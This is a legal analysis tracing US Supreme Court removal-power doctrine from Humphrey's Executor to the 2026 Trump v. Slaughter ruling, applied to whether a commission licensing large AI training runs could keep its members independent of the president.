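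Olson lost by seven votes to one. Chief Justice William Rehnquist stopped sorting offices into categories and asked instead whether the restriction on dismissal prevented the president from doing his constitutional duty. He thought it did not. Morrison was an inferior officer with one investigation to conduct, she had no power to make policy for the government, and the attorney general could still dismiss her for misconduct. In footnote 28, Rehnquist conceded that even the FTC's 1935 powers would now count as "'executive,' at least to some degree".

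*Morrison* had a mixed effect on regulatory commissions. Rehnquist replaced Sutherland's reason for protecting the FTC with a more generous one, since a test that allows Congress to protect a prosecutor can surely allow it to protect a trade commissioner. Justice Antonin Scalia, the lone dissenter, complained that the majority had thrown *Humphrey's Executor* into the dustbin. The justices still disagreed in 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that *Morrison* had applied and expanded *Humphrey's Executor*, while the majority answered that Rehnquist had abandoned the rigid categories "at least for inferior officers". Commissioners are principal officers, so on the *Slaughter* majority's reading, *Morrison* weakened the old justification for protecting them without supplying a new one.

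### Two layers of protection

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to regulate the firms that audit listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appointed its five members and could dismiss them only for serious misconduct. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the parties and the Court assumed that the president could likewise dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause, although Datla and Revesz found no such limit in the statute. Board members therefore had two layers of protection. A president who thought a member was doing badly could not dismiss that member, and could not dismiss the commissioners merely for disagreeing with him about it.

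Chief Justice John Roberts held for a majority of five that two layers of removal protection were too many. He reasoned that a president can hold commissioners responsible for what happens below them when only the commissioners are protected, but when the board members below them are protected too, nobody he controls is fully responsible. Justice Stephen Breyer replied for the four dissenters that removing one layer changed little, because a president who cannot dismiss the commissioners still cannot make them dismiss a board member. Breyer had a point about the mechanics. Nobody had asked the Court to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, so Roberts had to accept it as it stood, but he declined to extend it.

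The case matters for a compute commission because an official below the commissioners might hold the cryptographic keys that let a large run start. After 2010, it would have been very risky for Congress to protect both the commissioners and this keyholder from dismissal. To avoid that risk, Congress would have had to let either the commissioners dismiss the keyholder at will or the president dismiss the commissioners at will. *Morrison* offered some support for the second design, because the attorney general who supervised the independent counsel had no removal protection. But that design oddly protects the keyholder and not the commissioners who give the keyholder instructions.

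### A single director

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 after the financial crisis, had a single director, whom the president appointed for five years and could dismiss only on the three grounds of the 1887 formula. When the bureau demanded documents from Seila Law, a California law firm that helped people with debts, the firm refused and argued that the director's protection was unconstitutional. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the Trump administration and the bureau's own director agreed with the firm, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to defend the statute.

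Roberts again wrote for five justices in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020). His starting point was that presidents may dismiss executive officials at will, and he treated the older cases as exceptions to that rule. The Congressional Research Service quotes the two that he left:

- "multimember expert agencies that do not wield substantial executive power", from *Humphrey's Executor*;
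- "inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority", from *Morrison*.

The bureau's director fitted neither exception. The director led the agency alone and could write binding rules under 19 statutes, decide cases inside the bureau and sue companies for large penalties. Roberts noted that the 1935 conclusion about the FTC's powers had "not withstood the test of time", but he did not overrule the case. He read it as a decision about the commission as Sutherland had described it, with no executive power.

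Roberts thought it mattered that the bureau had one head instead of five, partly because of the timing of appointments. With staggered terms, each president gets to fill some seats on a commission and usually to choose its chair. A president who took office just after a new director had started might never appoint anyone to run the bureau. The bureau also drew its money from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual budget, which gave the president one less way to influence it. Roberts also thought it endangered liberty for one official to hold that much power without having to persuade colleagues or obey a superior.

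Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices, thought he had this backwards. A president can watch and pressure one director more easily than five commissioners, and it is clear whom to blame when something goes wrong. If Congress may protect commissioners, who share responsibility, then protecting a single head should trouble the Court less. Her larger objection was to the rule itself. The Constitution mentions no general power to dismiss officials, and it lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for running the government. In her view, Congress could decide how much independence an agency needed, as long as it did not stop the president from carrying out his own constitutional duties. She thought *Humphrey's Executor* and *Morrison* applied that principle, and she accused the majority of reducing them to exceptions to a rule it had just announced.

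Kagan wrote that a single director is easier for a president to watch, while Roberts wrote that one is harder for a new president to outvote. After *Seila Law*, adding a removal clause to the 2024 bill would not have been enough to make its Under Secretary of Commerce independent.

A year later the Court applied the ruling to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It too had a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could dismiss only "for cause". Shareholders of the two companies had lost money under an agreement the agency made to send nearly all the companies' profits to the Treasury, and they argued that the agency was unconstitutional. Defenders of the agency replied that it was much less powerful than the consumer bureau and that a bare "for cause" clause restricted the president only weakly.

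The Court rejected both arguments in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). Justice Samuel Alito wrote that courts are poorly suited to compare the importance of different agencies' powers, and that even a modest restriction on removing an agency's single head was unconstitutional. Kagan accepted the result because *Seila Law* was now precedent, but she did not accept Alito's reasoning. The Court also said it generally presumes that the president may dismiss an agency's head at will when the statute doesn't address removal, which made *Wiener* look like a special rule for tribunals.

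### What happens to the agency

The Court has responded to these violations by deleting the removal clause and leaving everything else in force, rather than closing the agency or cancelling its powers until Congress rewrote the statute. The accounting board kept regulating auditors after 2010, but the SEC could now dismiss its members at will. In *Seila Law*, seven justices, including the four who thought the director's protection valid, agreed that the consumer bureau should survive without it. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch would have refused to enforce the bureau's demand for documents and left Congress to fix the statute.

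The usual justification for deleting only the removal clause is that Congress would rather have an agency under the president's control than no agency. That is often a fair guess about consumer protection, but a much worse one about a compute veto if Congress agreed to create the veto only because the president would not control it. Deleting the clause would then give him the power that the design was meant to keep from him. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the dissenters stressed that independence had been central to Congress when it created such agencies. The Supreme Court majority replied that this bears only on whether the rest of a statute should survive, and that the dissenters could raise it in a case that presented that question.

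*Collins* also limited what a regulated company can gain by suing. The housing agency's directors had taken office lawfully, so their past decisions were not automatically void. The shareholders had to show that the removal clause itself had harmed them, for example because a president had wanted to dismiss the director but believed he could not. A developer refused a training licence would face the same difficulty, and might prove that the commissioners' protection was unconstitutional but still not get the licence.

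### A training licence in 1935, 1988 and 2021

Would the 1887 removal clause have been valid if Congress had applied it to a commission that licensed large training runs? The commission would have five members serving staggered terms, with no more than three from one party. It would write safety standards, hold hearings on applications and refuse those that fell short.

Under the law of 1935, removal protections for a commission with a veto over large AI training runs would probably have held, because of the way the commission would make decisions. Turning a general statute into detailed standards is what Sutherland called quasi-legislative, and ruling on an application after a hearing is close to what he called quasi-judicial. The Interstate Commerce Commission had a similar power, since railways had needed its permission to build new lines since 1920, and both sides in *Humphrey's Executor*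 treated the removal protections of that commission and the FTC as either both valid or both invalid. The AI commission would have been on weaker ground if it also raided data centres and prosecuted offenders, since that looks like the work of purely executive officers. Congress could have left those jobs to the Justice Department, but then the president's own prosecutors would have decided whether to enforce a refusal.

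After *Morrison* in 1988, the answer would have depended on how far the commission interfered with the president's own duties, rather than on how its powers were labelled. The commission would have lacked the features that reassured Rehnquist about the independent counsel, since its members would be principal officers with a permanent remit and the power to make policy. Still, *Morrison* left the result of *Humphrey's Executor* alone, and a president can carry out his constitutional duties without personally deciding which companies may train large models. Military models are harder, because if the commission could refuse a run that the armed forces wanted, the president could argue that it was obstructing him as commander in chief. If the statute had exempted military runs, the removal protection would probably have survived. But the exemption would also cover one of the runs that most needs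 an independent check, in which a friendly company trains a model for the president's security services.

Under the case law as it stood in 2021, the decisive fact was the commission's power over private companies. Its five members and party balance met one part of the first exception in *Seila Law*. It failed the other part, which required an agency to lack substantial executive power, because it could write binding rules and forbid companies to use their own computers for a particular purpose. It also could not have relied on a narrow remit for protection, given Alito's reluctance to rank agencies by importance.

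Yet the case was not hopeless. *Humphrey's Executor* was still a precedent that lower courts had to follow, and Roberts himself had suggested in *Seila Law* that Congress might respond by turning the consumer bureau into a multimember agency. That would have been strange advice if he thought that a commission with the bureau's powers was equally invalid. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the protection of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which also regulates private companies. Much depended on how a judge read the 1935 case. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court listed readings that judges and litigants had proposed by then, and they give a compute commission quite different prospects:

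| Whom *Humphrey's Executor* protects, on each reading | Commission licensing training runs |
|---|---|
| Members of every multimember agency | Protected |
| Members of agencies balanced by party | Protected, because of its party limit |
| Members of agencies with some executive power, but not a lot | Probably not protected |
| Members of agencies that do not use powers belonging to the president alone | Protected, except perhaps over military runs |
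| Members of agencies materially the same as the FTC of 1935 | Doubtful, since the FTC did not license companies |

A drafter in 2021 could improve the odds that removal protections would hold by copying the old FTC's structure as closely as possible, but the old FTC's powers would not be enough for a veto over training runs. In 1935 the FTC could order a company to stop an unfair practice, but had to ask a court of appeals to enforce the order. A commission with only that power would have to wait until a training run had begun, and the model might be finished by the time the court ruled.

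## The dismissals of 2025 and what happened while the courts decided

Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan wrote in her dissent in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025) that no president since the 1950s had tried to remove a member of a classic independent agency without a legitimate reason. Donald Trump did so one week into his second term. By July 2026 he had dismissed dozens of officials who had for-cause protection, and members of at least eight agencies had sued, according to the Congressional Research Service. The dismissed members in the leading cases had a statute and a Supreme Court precedent on their side, but they still spent most of the litigation out of office.

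### Dismissals at four agencies

The National Labor Relations Board decides disputes between employers and workers. A president may remove a member for neglect of duty or malfeasance, after notice and a hearing, but "for no other cause". This standard is stricter than the 1887 formula, which also allows dismissal for inefficiency and does not mention a hearing.

In *Wilcox v. Trump*, District Judge Beryl Howell (2025) described the first dismissal. Trump replaced the board's chair, Gwynne Wilcox, with her colleague Marvin Kaplan. Then, shortly before 11 pm on 27 January 2025, a White House personnel official emailed Wilcox to dismiss her from the board. The official called her a "far-left" appointee with "no place" in the administration, Law & Crime reported, and claimed in a footnote that the limit on removal was unconstitutional. Nobody had accused her of neglecting her duties. The government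 later conceded in court that the dismissal broke the statute and relied on the Constitution alone, so the statute's tighter wording did not protect her.

In February Trump dismissed Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs. In March he dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, and in May he dismissed the three Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission. He gave those three no explanation, according to Keller and Heckman's *Supreme Court Stays Reinstatement of CPSC Democratic Commissioners*. Kagan later pointed out that everyone agreed Congress had prohibited all these removals.

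The labor board's own staff carried out Wilcox's dismissal. The director of administration, who reports to Kaplan, the chair, cut off her accounts and told her to clear out her office. If a member of a compute commission held one of the cryptographic keys for large training runs, the chair's staff could probably cancel that key just as quickly, and presidents usually choose the chair.

### Trump v. Wilcox

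On 6 March Howell ordered Kaplan and his staff to let Wilcox return to work. No president had removed a member of the board in its ninety years, and Howell held that *Humphrey's Executor* still bound her court. Another district judge had reinstated Harris two days earlier. Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, then paused both rulings. According to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*, the full court lifted the pause by seven votes to four. It reasoned that the Supreme Court had repeatedly described *Humphrey's Executor* as a precedent that lower courts must follow.

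On 9 April, the government asked the Supreme Court for a stay, an order that suspends a lower court's ruling during an appeal. Chief Justice John Roberts suspended both reinstatements the same day (Supreme Court docket *No. 24A966*, 2025). By then, Wilcox had lost her seat three times and regained it twice in just over ten weeks.

On 22 May the full Supreme Court granted the stay by six votes to three. The majority thought the government would probably show that both boards exercise "considerable executive power", but declined to say whether either fell within an exception for independent agencies. It judged that letting dismissed members continue to use executive power would do more harm than preventing a "wrongfully removed officer" from doing her statutory duty. It added that a stay would avoid the disruption of repeatedly removing and reinstating officials.

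Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, thought the majority had compared the wrong interests. She focused on Congress's decision to have experts from both parties make certain judgments without full White House control, and on the public's interest in that arrangement. She saw little urgency on the president's side, since fourteen presidents had lived with such restrictions since 1935. She also noted that Wilcox and Harris were in office when the case arrived, so the majority's order caused more disruption.

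Which interests a court weighs would matter a great deal to a compute commission. Suppose its members refuse a dangerous training run and the president dismisses two of them. Under the majority's approach, a court would weigh the president's loss of control against the dismissed members' inability to serve. It would not weigh the danger of the run, which was the reason for having a commission. Kagan's approach would at least let the court consider that danger.

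The majority also said that its order did not threaten the Federal Reserve, which it called "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". Kagan replied that the Federal Reserve's independence also rested largely on *Humphrey's Executor*. She thought the majority was undermining that precedent on the emergency docket, where the Court rules quickly and with little argument, and then inventing an exception to limit the damage.

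### From one interim order to the next

A district judge reinstated the three product-safety commissioners on 13 June, Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets Trump Oust Top Consumer-Safety Officials* (2025) reported. According to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. Boyle*, the government applied for a stay on 2 July and got it three weeks later, so the commissioners were back in their jobs for less than six weeks.

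The Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025) wrote that *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the case. It explained that interim orders do not settle the law but should guide how lower courts use their discretion in similar cases. So a judge who wanted to keep a dismissed commissioner in office now had to explain why the commissioner's case differed from *Wilcox*. The majority repeated the comparison of harms but not its earlier prediction about executive power. Kagan objected that one barely explained order now rested on another. Justice Brett Kavanaugh supported the stay but would have taken up the underlying question at once, because lower courts cannot overrule a Supreme Court precedent and waiting for them only prolongs the uncertainty.

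A district judge reinstated Slaughter on 17 July, and the D.C. Circuit refused a stay, finding that the government had "no likelihood of success" because *Humphrey's Executor* was about the same agency. On 22 September the Supreme Court granted the stay, which kept her out of office, without explaining why. It also agreed to hear the case before the appeals court had decided the appeal. It asked the parties to argue whether it should overrule *Humphrey's Executor* and whether a federal court may prevent someone's removal from office at all. If courts had no such power, a commissioner who won her lawsuit might get only back pay, as Humphrey's estate did.

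Kagan dissented again. She wrote that the majority had, "stay order by stay order", given the president full control of agencies that Congress had made independent, and that it should not use emergency orders to permit what its own precedent forbade. She also suspected that the majority was eager to overrule the precedent, and in June 2026 it did. That ruling is the best defence of the stays, because if the FTC's removal clause was unconstitutional all along, the stay did not keep Slaughter from an office she was entitled to hold. But nobody could have known that for certain in September 2025, and the Court resolved the uncertainty in the president's favour for the nine months until the ruling.

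Not every interim order went the president's way. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, could keep working during her lawsuit because the Supreme Court refused to stay a ruling in her favour, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve also stayed in office. Neither led an ordinary regulatory commission, the kind of agency that a body licensing training runs would most resemble.

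### Litigation time and training time

| Dismissed officials | Dismissal | District court's reinstatement order | Supreme Court's stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcox, labor board | 27 January 2025 | 6 March 2025 | 9 April 2025, extended on 22 May |
| Harris, merit board | February 2025 | 4 March 2025 | 9 April 2025, extended on 22 May |
| Slaughter, FTC | March 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
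| Boyle, Hoehn-Saric and Trumka, product safety | May 2025 | 13 June 2025 | 23 July 2025 |

The Supreme Court decided Slaughter's case on 29 June 2026, about 15 months after her dismissal. She could have served for at most 67 days of that time, between the July order and the September stay.

Large training runs take much less time than Slaughter's lawsuit did. Epoch AI gives training times for six models that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ranging from 89 days for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B to 104 days for Mistral Large, with Grok 3 at 90 and GPT-4 at 95. A developer could complete four such runs in a row in the time the lawsuit took. The newest of the six models dates from February 2025, so current runs may be longer.

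Training runs are unlikely to become as long as the lawsuit, though. Epoch AI estimates that training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But chips and algorithms keep improving, so beyond a certain length a developer does better to start later with better ones. Epoch puts the longest sensible run at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months, which is still shorter than the lawsuit's 15 months.

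So the interim order would decide who controls a veto over training runs. Suppose a company friendly to the president applies for a licence and most commissioners intend to refuse it. The president dismisses enough members to change the result, and those who remain approve the run the next day. Wilcox got her first ruling in 38 days, which was fast for a court, but a 90-day run would be almost half finished by then. If the Supreme Court then stayed the dismissed members' reinstatement, the run would finish more than a year before a final judgment. That judgment could restore the members to office but not undo the training, and the developer might already have copied the model's weights to several places.

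A rival developer wrongly refused a licence might eventually get one, but the delay would still harm it. If the compute used in the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year, it would grow more than sevenfold in 15 months. A run that would have matched the leaders when the rival applied would be far behind them by the time the court ruled.

A statute could require developers to apply earlier, when they begin the work that leads up to the final training run. Epoch AI points out that this run is only the last step in making a model, and that it follows a long period in which the company runs smaller experiments, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. An earlier application would give the commission more time to examine the plan, but it would do little for dismissed members, because the president could wait until just before the vote to dismiss them.

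All this assumes that the members have a plausible claim, which most members of a new licensing commission probably would not have after the final ruling in *Slaughter*.

### A board without a quorum

The labor board has five seats and needs three members to act. Two seats were already empty when Trump dismissed Wilcox, so removing her left the board one member short. It had no authority to decide cases for 37 days, from 28 January until Howell's ruling on 6 March, according to Employment Law Worldview.

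The agency stayed open during that time because its general counsel and regional directors work separately from the board. They could still investigate complaints, and administrative law judges could still hold hearings and propose orders. A proposed order becomes final if neither side objects, but the board must rule on any objections, and it could not do so without a quorum. An employer who had lost could therefore postpone an order to rehire someone just by objecting.

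For a commission that licenses training runs, the effect of such a gap would depend on the default rule. If undecided runs could go ahead, a developer could get through more than a third of a 90-day run in 37 days, before the commission could vote. The president also has a lot of control over how long the gap lasts, since only he can nominate new members.

The labor board's members serve staggered terms, and by custom its seats are divided between the parties. Neither feature kept the board working, because the president could stop it by removing one member.

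### Executive Order 14215

Trump also claimed control over commissions whose members were still in office. On 18 February 2025, he signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025). Its first section says that "so-called independent regulatory agencies" have exercised executive power with too little presidential supervision. The rest sets up ways to supervise them without dismissing anyone.

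Sections 1 and 3 of Trump's order require independent agencies to send their significant rules, both draft and final, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office, before publishing them. Ordinary departments have had to do this since 1993, under an order by President Clinton. If a compute commission had to follow Trump's order, the White House could hold up its safety standards or a change to the FLOP threshold. A decision on a single licence probably would not go through this review, since it is not a rule.

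Under section 4, the director of the White House budget office sets performance standards for the heads of independent agencies and reports to the president on how well they meet them. If a statute allows dismissal for inefficiency, a president could cite a run of bad reports as grounds for removal.

After Congress grants money to agencies, the budget office releases it in portions called apportionments. Section 5 of the order directs the office's director to adjust these to advance the president's policies, and allows the adjustments to bar spending on particular activities or projects if the law permits. A commission could keep its money for salaries but lose its budget for inspecting data centres. It would then have to rely on the figures that developers report about themselves.

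Section 6 requires the chairs to consult regularly with the budget office and the president's domestic and economic policy councils. Each agency must also create a White House liaison post in a job category meant for political appointees, and get the budget office to clear its strategic plan. The White House would probably learn early which applications the commission was considering and how its members were leaning, though none of these requirements formally changes a vote.

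Section 7 is the biggest threat to a licensing commission. It makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all employees of the executive branch, and forbids them to present a different interpretation as the position of the United States without permission. Its definition of "employees," taken from the civil-service code, probably includes commissioners.

Suppose the statute required a licence for any "training run" above 10²⁷ FLOP. When a friendly company wanted to adapt an existing model for the security services, the attorney general could declare that further training of an existing model does not count. He could also decide that a rival's separate experiments add up to a single run. Either opinion would settle the case without a commission vote or the dismissal of a commissioner. A developer could still ask a court to reject the interpretation, but that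 takes time, and a company that had escaped the licence requirement would have no reason to sue.

Commissioners with secure tenure might ignore the order, and to remove them the president would then have to argue that disobeying him was neglect of duty or malfeasance. Those he can dismiss at will would risk their jobs. Section 7 of the order therefore depends a good deal on the removal power, while Section 5 depends on it much less because the budget office can withhold money without any commissioner's help. The order requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law", so Congress could try to block parts of it by writing explicit exceptions into a commission's statute.

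Trump's order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, such as setting interest rates, but covers the Board of Governors when it supervises and regulates banks. By the same distinction, a compute commission would not be exempt, because deciding whether a company may train a large model is much more like supervising banks than setting interest rates.

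## Trump v. Slaughter and a commission that licenses training runs

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC. Trump had cited Article II and told her and Alvaro Bedoya, the commission's other Democrat, that keeping them in office was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He had not accused her of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Bedoya later resigned, so Slaughter continued the lawsuit alone. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the FTC's for-cause protection violated the separation of powers, and he did not consider the case close.

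The ruling formally covers only the FTC, and Roberts wrote that it did not decide the cases of officials who were not before the Court. But his reasoning applies much more broadly. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress probably can no longer give for-cause protection to the members of any commission that exercises executive power. A commission that licenses training runs almost certainly exercises that power.

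### What counts as executive power

Roberts did not fully define executive power, but he gave a working rule. An agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". With "quasis", he mocks the labels "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" in *Humphrey's Executor*.

The Court based its decision on three of the FTC's powers. First, the FTC makes binding rules, for example about which practices are "unfair or deceptive" and how websites must get parents' consent before collecting children's data. Second, it investigates companies, rules on their cases itself, and can make them obey its orders, on pain of fines, before a court has considered the matter. Third, it sues companies in federal court and chooses what to ask for, from an injunction to refunds. In 2025 one of these suits ended in a $2.5 billion judgment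 against Amazon.

Roberts called each of the three powers executive and made no exception for agencies with only a little executive power. *Humphrey's Executor* now covers only agencies that exercise no executive power, and the Supreme Court overruled the rest of it. A compute commission therefore could not save its removal clause by having five members or limiting how many could belong to one party, since the FTC had both features.

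Congress's reason for creating a commission does not matter under this rule either. Slaughter had asked the Court to uphold removal protection whenever Congress had reasonably granted it. A compute veto would have had a strong case under that test, because a president could abuse it. Roberts rejected the test because he thought it would let Congress remove the Environmental Protection Agency, or most of the Justice Department, from the president's control. Sotomayor replied in dissent that *Humphrey's Executor* had been law for more than ninety years and Congress had not turned the Environmental Protection Agency into a protected commission.

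Slaughter also argued that Congress had relied on the old precedent when it designed dozens of agencies. Roberts answered that Congress has no legitimate interest in keeping power that the Constitution gives to someone else. A new compute commission would have a weaker reliance argument than the FTC, because the Congress that created it would know the precedent was gone.

The majority did not need to decide whether a judge may prevent an official's removal from office, because Slaughter had no right to stay. The three dissenters would have held that a judge may. The question matters only for officials who still have valid removal protection.

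### A threshold, a licence and an injunction

A statute could require a licence for any training run that poses a serious risk to public safety, and let a commission decide which runs those are. Suppose the commission then issued a rule setting the threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the Supreme Court's rule, it would be exercising executive power, because it would be giving the vague phrase "serious risk to public safety" a precise meaning and binding private companies to it, much as the FTC does with "deceptive practices".

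Congress could write the threshold into the statute, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a single training run. Roberts quoted a 1986 decision which held that interpreting a statute to implement it is "the very essence" of executing the law. A fixed threshold would therefore give the commission less discretion, but the commission would still be part of the executive branch.

The majority did not discuss licensing, but it is fairly safe to infer that its reasoning extends to a refused licence, which resembles one of the FTC's in-house orders. The commission applies its standards to the application and issues a decision that binds the developer unless a court changes it. If the statute forbids runs while their applications are pending, the commission has even more power than the FTC, because it could stop a run by doing nothing, whereas the FTC must find an unlawful practice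 and start a case.

A commission that grants licences is probably still acting against companies, because the statute forbids the run and the commission decides which companies remain subject to the ban. Defending the removal clause on the ground that a licence is a benefit would therefore probably fail. Two of the separate opinions also suggest that the ruling covers licensing. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, included the Federal Communications Commission's power to license broadcasters among the powers that independent agencies exercise and presidents will now control. Sotomayor named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, among the bodies likely to become purely executive agencies.

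Using cryptographic keys instead of paper licences wouldn't help the commissioners keep their removal protections. A commission that withholds a key carries out a statute against a private party very directly, because it stops a company from using its own chips and needs no prosecutor or judge to do so.

If a developer started a training run without a licence and no lock on the chips prevented it, the commission would ask a federal court for an injunction. This step is the easiest to classify because Roberts placed the decision to sue at the core of executive power and wrote that Congress may not separate it from the executive branch.

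A drafter might try to rescue the removal clause by giving some of these jobs to another body:

| Commission's job | Similar FTC power | What happens if another body does it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the FLOP threshold by rule | Defining deceptive practices | The removal clause still fails, because the commission rules on licences |
| Grant or refuse licences | In-house orders backed by fines | The commission loses its veto, and the clause still fails if it makes rules or sues |
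| Sue to stop an unlicensed run | Civil suits in federal court | The clause still fails, and if the Justice Department sues instead, the president's lawyers decide whether to enforce a refusal |

Only a commission that gave up all three jobs would have a good claim to removal protection, but it could then no longer veto training runs.

### A commission that only investigates and reports

Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, as long as it does not "foist" them on the president. He cited a 1976 decision that distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform, which may count as helping the legislature. He also noted that Congress had chartered the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University, neither of which has executive power. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join the part of the opinion containing these last two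 points, but it still had five votes.

A compute commission of this kind could ask developers what they planned to train, hire engineers to assess the risks, hold hearings and publish its findings. It could warn Congress that a company was about to start a run of 10²⁷ FLOP without adequate safety tests. But it could not set a binding threshold, refuse a licence, withhold a key or seek an injunction. To stop the run, Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto. Even if he signed it, a run of about three months might already be over.

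The commission might also struggle to get information. The Supreme Court treated the FTC's investigations of companies and its in-house enforcement as executive power. If a compute commission could fine developers for withholding training logs, a court might well decide that it too was executing a mandate against private parties. Without the power to fine, the commission would depend on what developers chose to reveal, unless a congressional committee demanded the documents on its behalf.

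Even a commission that only investigated might lose its removal protection. Sotomayor lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies that the ruling could transform. The majority's wording suggests that an investigative body that reports to Congress has a better claim to protection than one that helps the president's departments enforce their rules.

A protected body with no veto could still make both kinds of abuse harder. If a friendly company skipped its safety tests, the body could say so publicly. If a government department refused a rival's application, the body could publish a finding that the planned run met the standards, and the rival could show it to a judge. Its members could disagree with the president without losing their jobs, which members of a licensing commission probably can't do after *Slaughter*.

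### What the Court left open

The majority excluded the Federal Reserve from its ruling because the Fed may belong to a historical tradition that began with the First and Second Banks of the United States. Those banks influenced monetary policy, and no president fully controlled them. The Supreme Court relied on that tradition when it upheld the Fed governors' protection from removal in *Trump v. Cook*, but a compute commission has no similar predecessor.

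Sotomayor asked how closely an agency must resemble the early banks to qualify, and what happens if Congress gives it functions those banks never had. For example, the Federal Reserve can already seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day. Anyone who wanted to protect a veto over training runs by giving it to the Federal Reserve would have to answer her second question.

Roberts also left open whether Congress may protect judges of the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims from removal. Both courts sit outside Article III of the Constitution, which gives ordinary federal judges life tenure. A drafter might try to rely on that open question by having a specialised tribunal decide every licence application, while a government department wrote the standards and sued offenders.

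It is not clear that such a tribunal would qualify. Sotomayor pointed out that, under the Court's precedents, agencies in the executive branch exercise executive power even when they decide cases. She also doubted that adjudicators could still rely on *Wiener*, the War Claims Commission case, because it rested on the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority's remark that the War Claims Commission only adjudicated gives a licensing tribunal some support, but not much.

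The National Labor Relations Board, which mostly decides disputes, has a similar problem. The National Law Review's *What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB* (2026) suggested that Gwynne Wilcox, its dismissed member, could argue that the board was closer to a specialised court than to the FTC. But the article predicted that the argument would fail because the board also investigates and enforces the law against private parties.

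In autumn 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Wilcox's case, according to The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies* (2026). This left in place a D.C. Circuit ruling for the president that predated *Slaughter*. The refusal was not a ruling on the merits, and a tribunal that never investigated or prosecuted anyone would have a better argument for removal protection than the labor board. Still, most drafters would not want a compute veto to depend on that argument.

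A tribunal that only heard appeals from the department's licensing decisions might be easier to defend, but it would protect only against wrongful refusals, which a rejected rival would appeal. A company that had been wrongly approved would have no reason to appeal, so the tribunal would never see the case unless the statute let someone else bring it.

The status of adjudicators also matters for the commission's staff. If an employee revealed that the commissioners had approved a dangerous run under pressure and then lost her job, she might have to take her case to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The National Law Review's *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders* (2026) warns that *Slaughter* could let an administration replace that board's members with loyalists, and describes the board's legal status as unresolved.

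Slaughter was a principal officer, and the majority did not decide how much removal protection Congress may give inferior officers. In a compute commission, these would probably include the keyholder and the head of the licensing staff. The Congressional Research Service identifies two older principles that the ruling may have called into question. One is that the power to appoint an official includes the power to remove them, unless a statute says otherwise. The other is that Congress may restrict the removal of some inferior officers whom a department head appoints.

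Sotomayor saw little in the majority's reasoning that would limit it to principal officers. Roberts had approvingly quoted James Madison's description of a chain of dependence running from the president to "the lowest officers", and the government's lawyer had accepted at the hearing that his argument's logic extends to inferior officers.

After the 2010 ruling against two layers of removal protection, Congress could still have protected either the commissioners or the keyholder. *Slaughter* rules out protecting the commissioners, so the keyholder is the only one Congress might still be able to protect.

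Protecting the keyholder from removal would help a little. The keyholder could refuse a president's order to unlock a run that the commission had not approved. But if the president replaced the commissioners and the new ones approved the run, refusing to release the key would probably be good cause for dismissal.

Courts were already considering the removal of officials below the top rank. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* (2026) reported in August that a federal appeals court would hear a case that fall on Trump's effort to dismiss two immigration judges. These judges decide cases inside the Justice Department, so the outcome could affect both the hearing officers and the keyholder of a compute commission.

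The president may not need a new court ruling to gain more control over the staff. Gorsuch noted that the usual civil-service protections do not cover certain policymaking jobs, and that presidents can add positions to that category. A 2026 regulation added tens of thousands, including some in independent agencies. An engineer who drafts safety standards for a compute commission could plausibly hold such a job.

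### If only the removal clause falls

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the rest of the FTC's statute survives without the removal clause, a question lawyers call severability, because the case did not present it. But in a footnote Roberts pointed to the Court's earlier practice of deleting only the removal clause. He recognised a possible exception where Congress would have preferred no agency at all to one whose members the president can dismiss at will.

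The dissenters had evidence of that kind for the FTC. Sotomayor quoted a 1941 history by Robert Cushman, who found that nobody had proposed creating the commission without making it independent. All six justices in the majority joined Roberts's footnote, including Thomas and Gorsuch, who in 2020 had refused to save the consumer bureau by removing one clause. But the footnote only describes past practice, so it does not commit either of them to follow that practice.

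If a court followed that practice with a compute statute, developers would still need a licence for training runs above the threshold and face penalties for training without one. The same commissioners would still decide whether to grant licences, but the president would control their veto because he could dismiss any of them for deciding against him.

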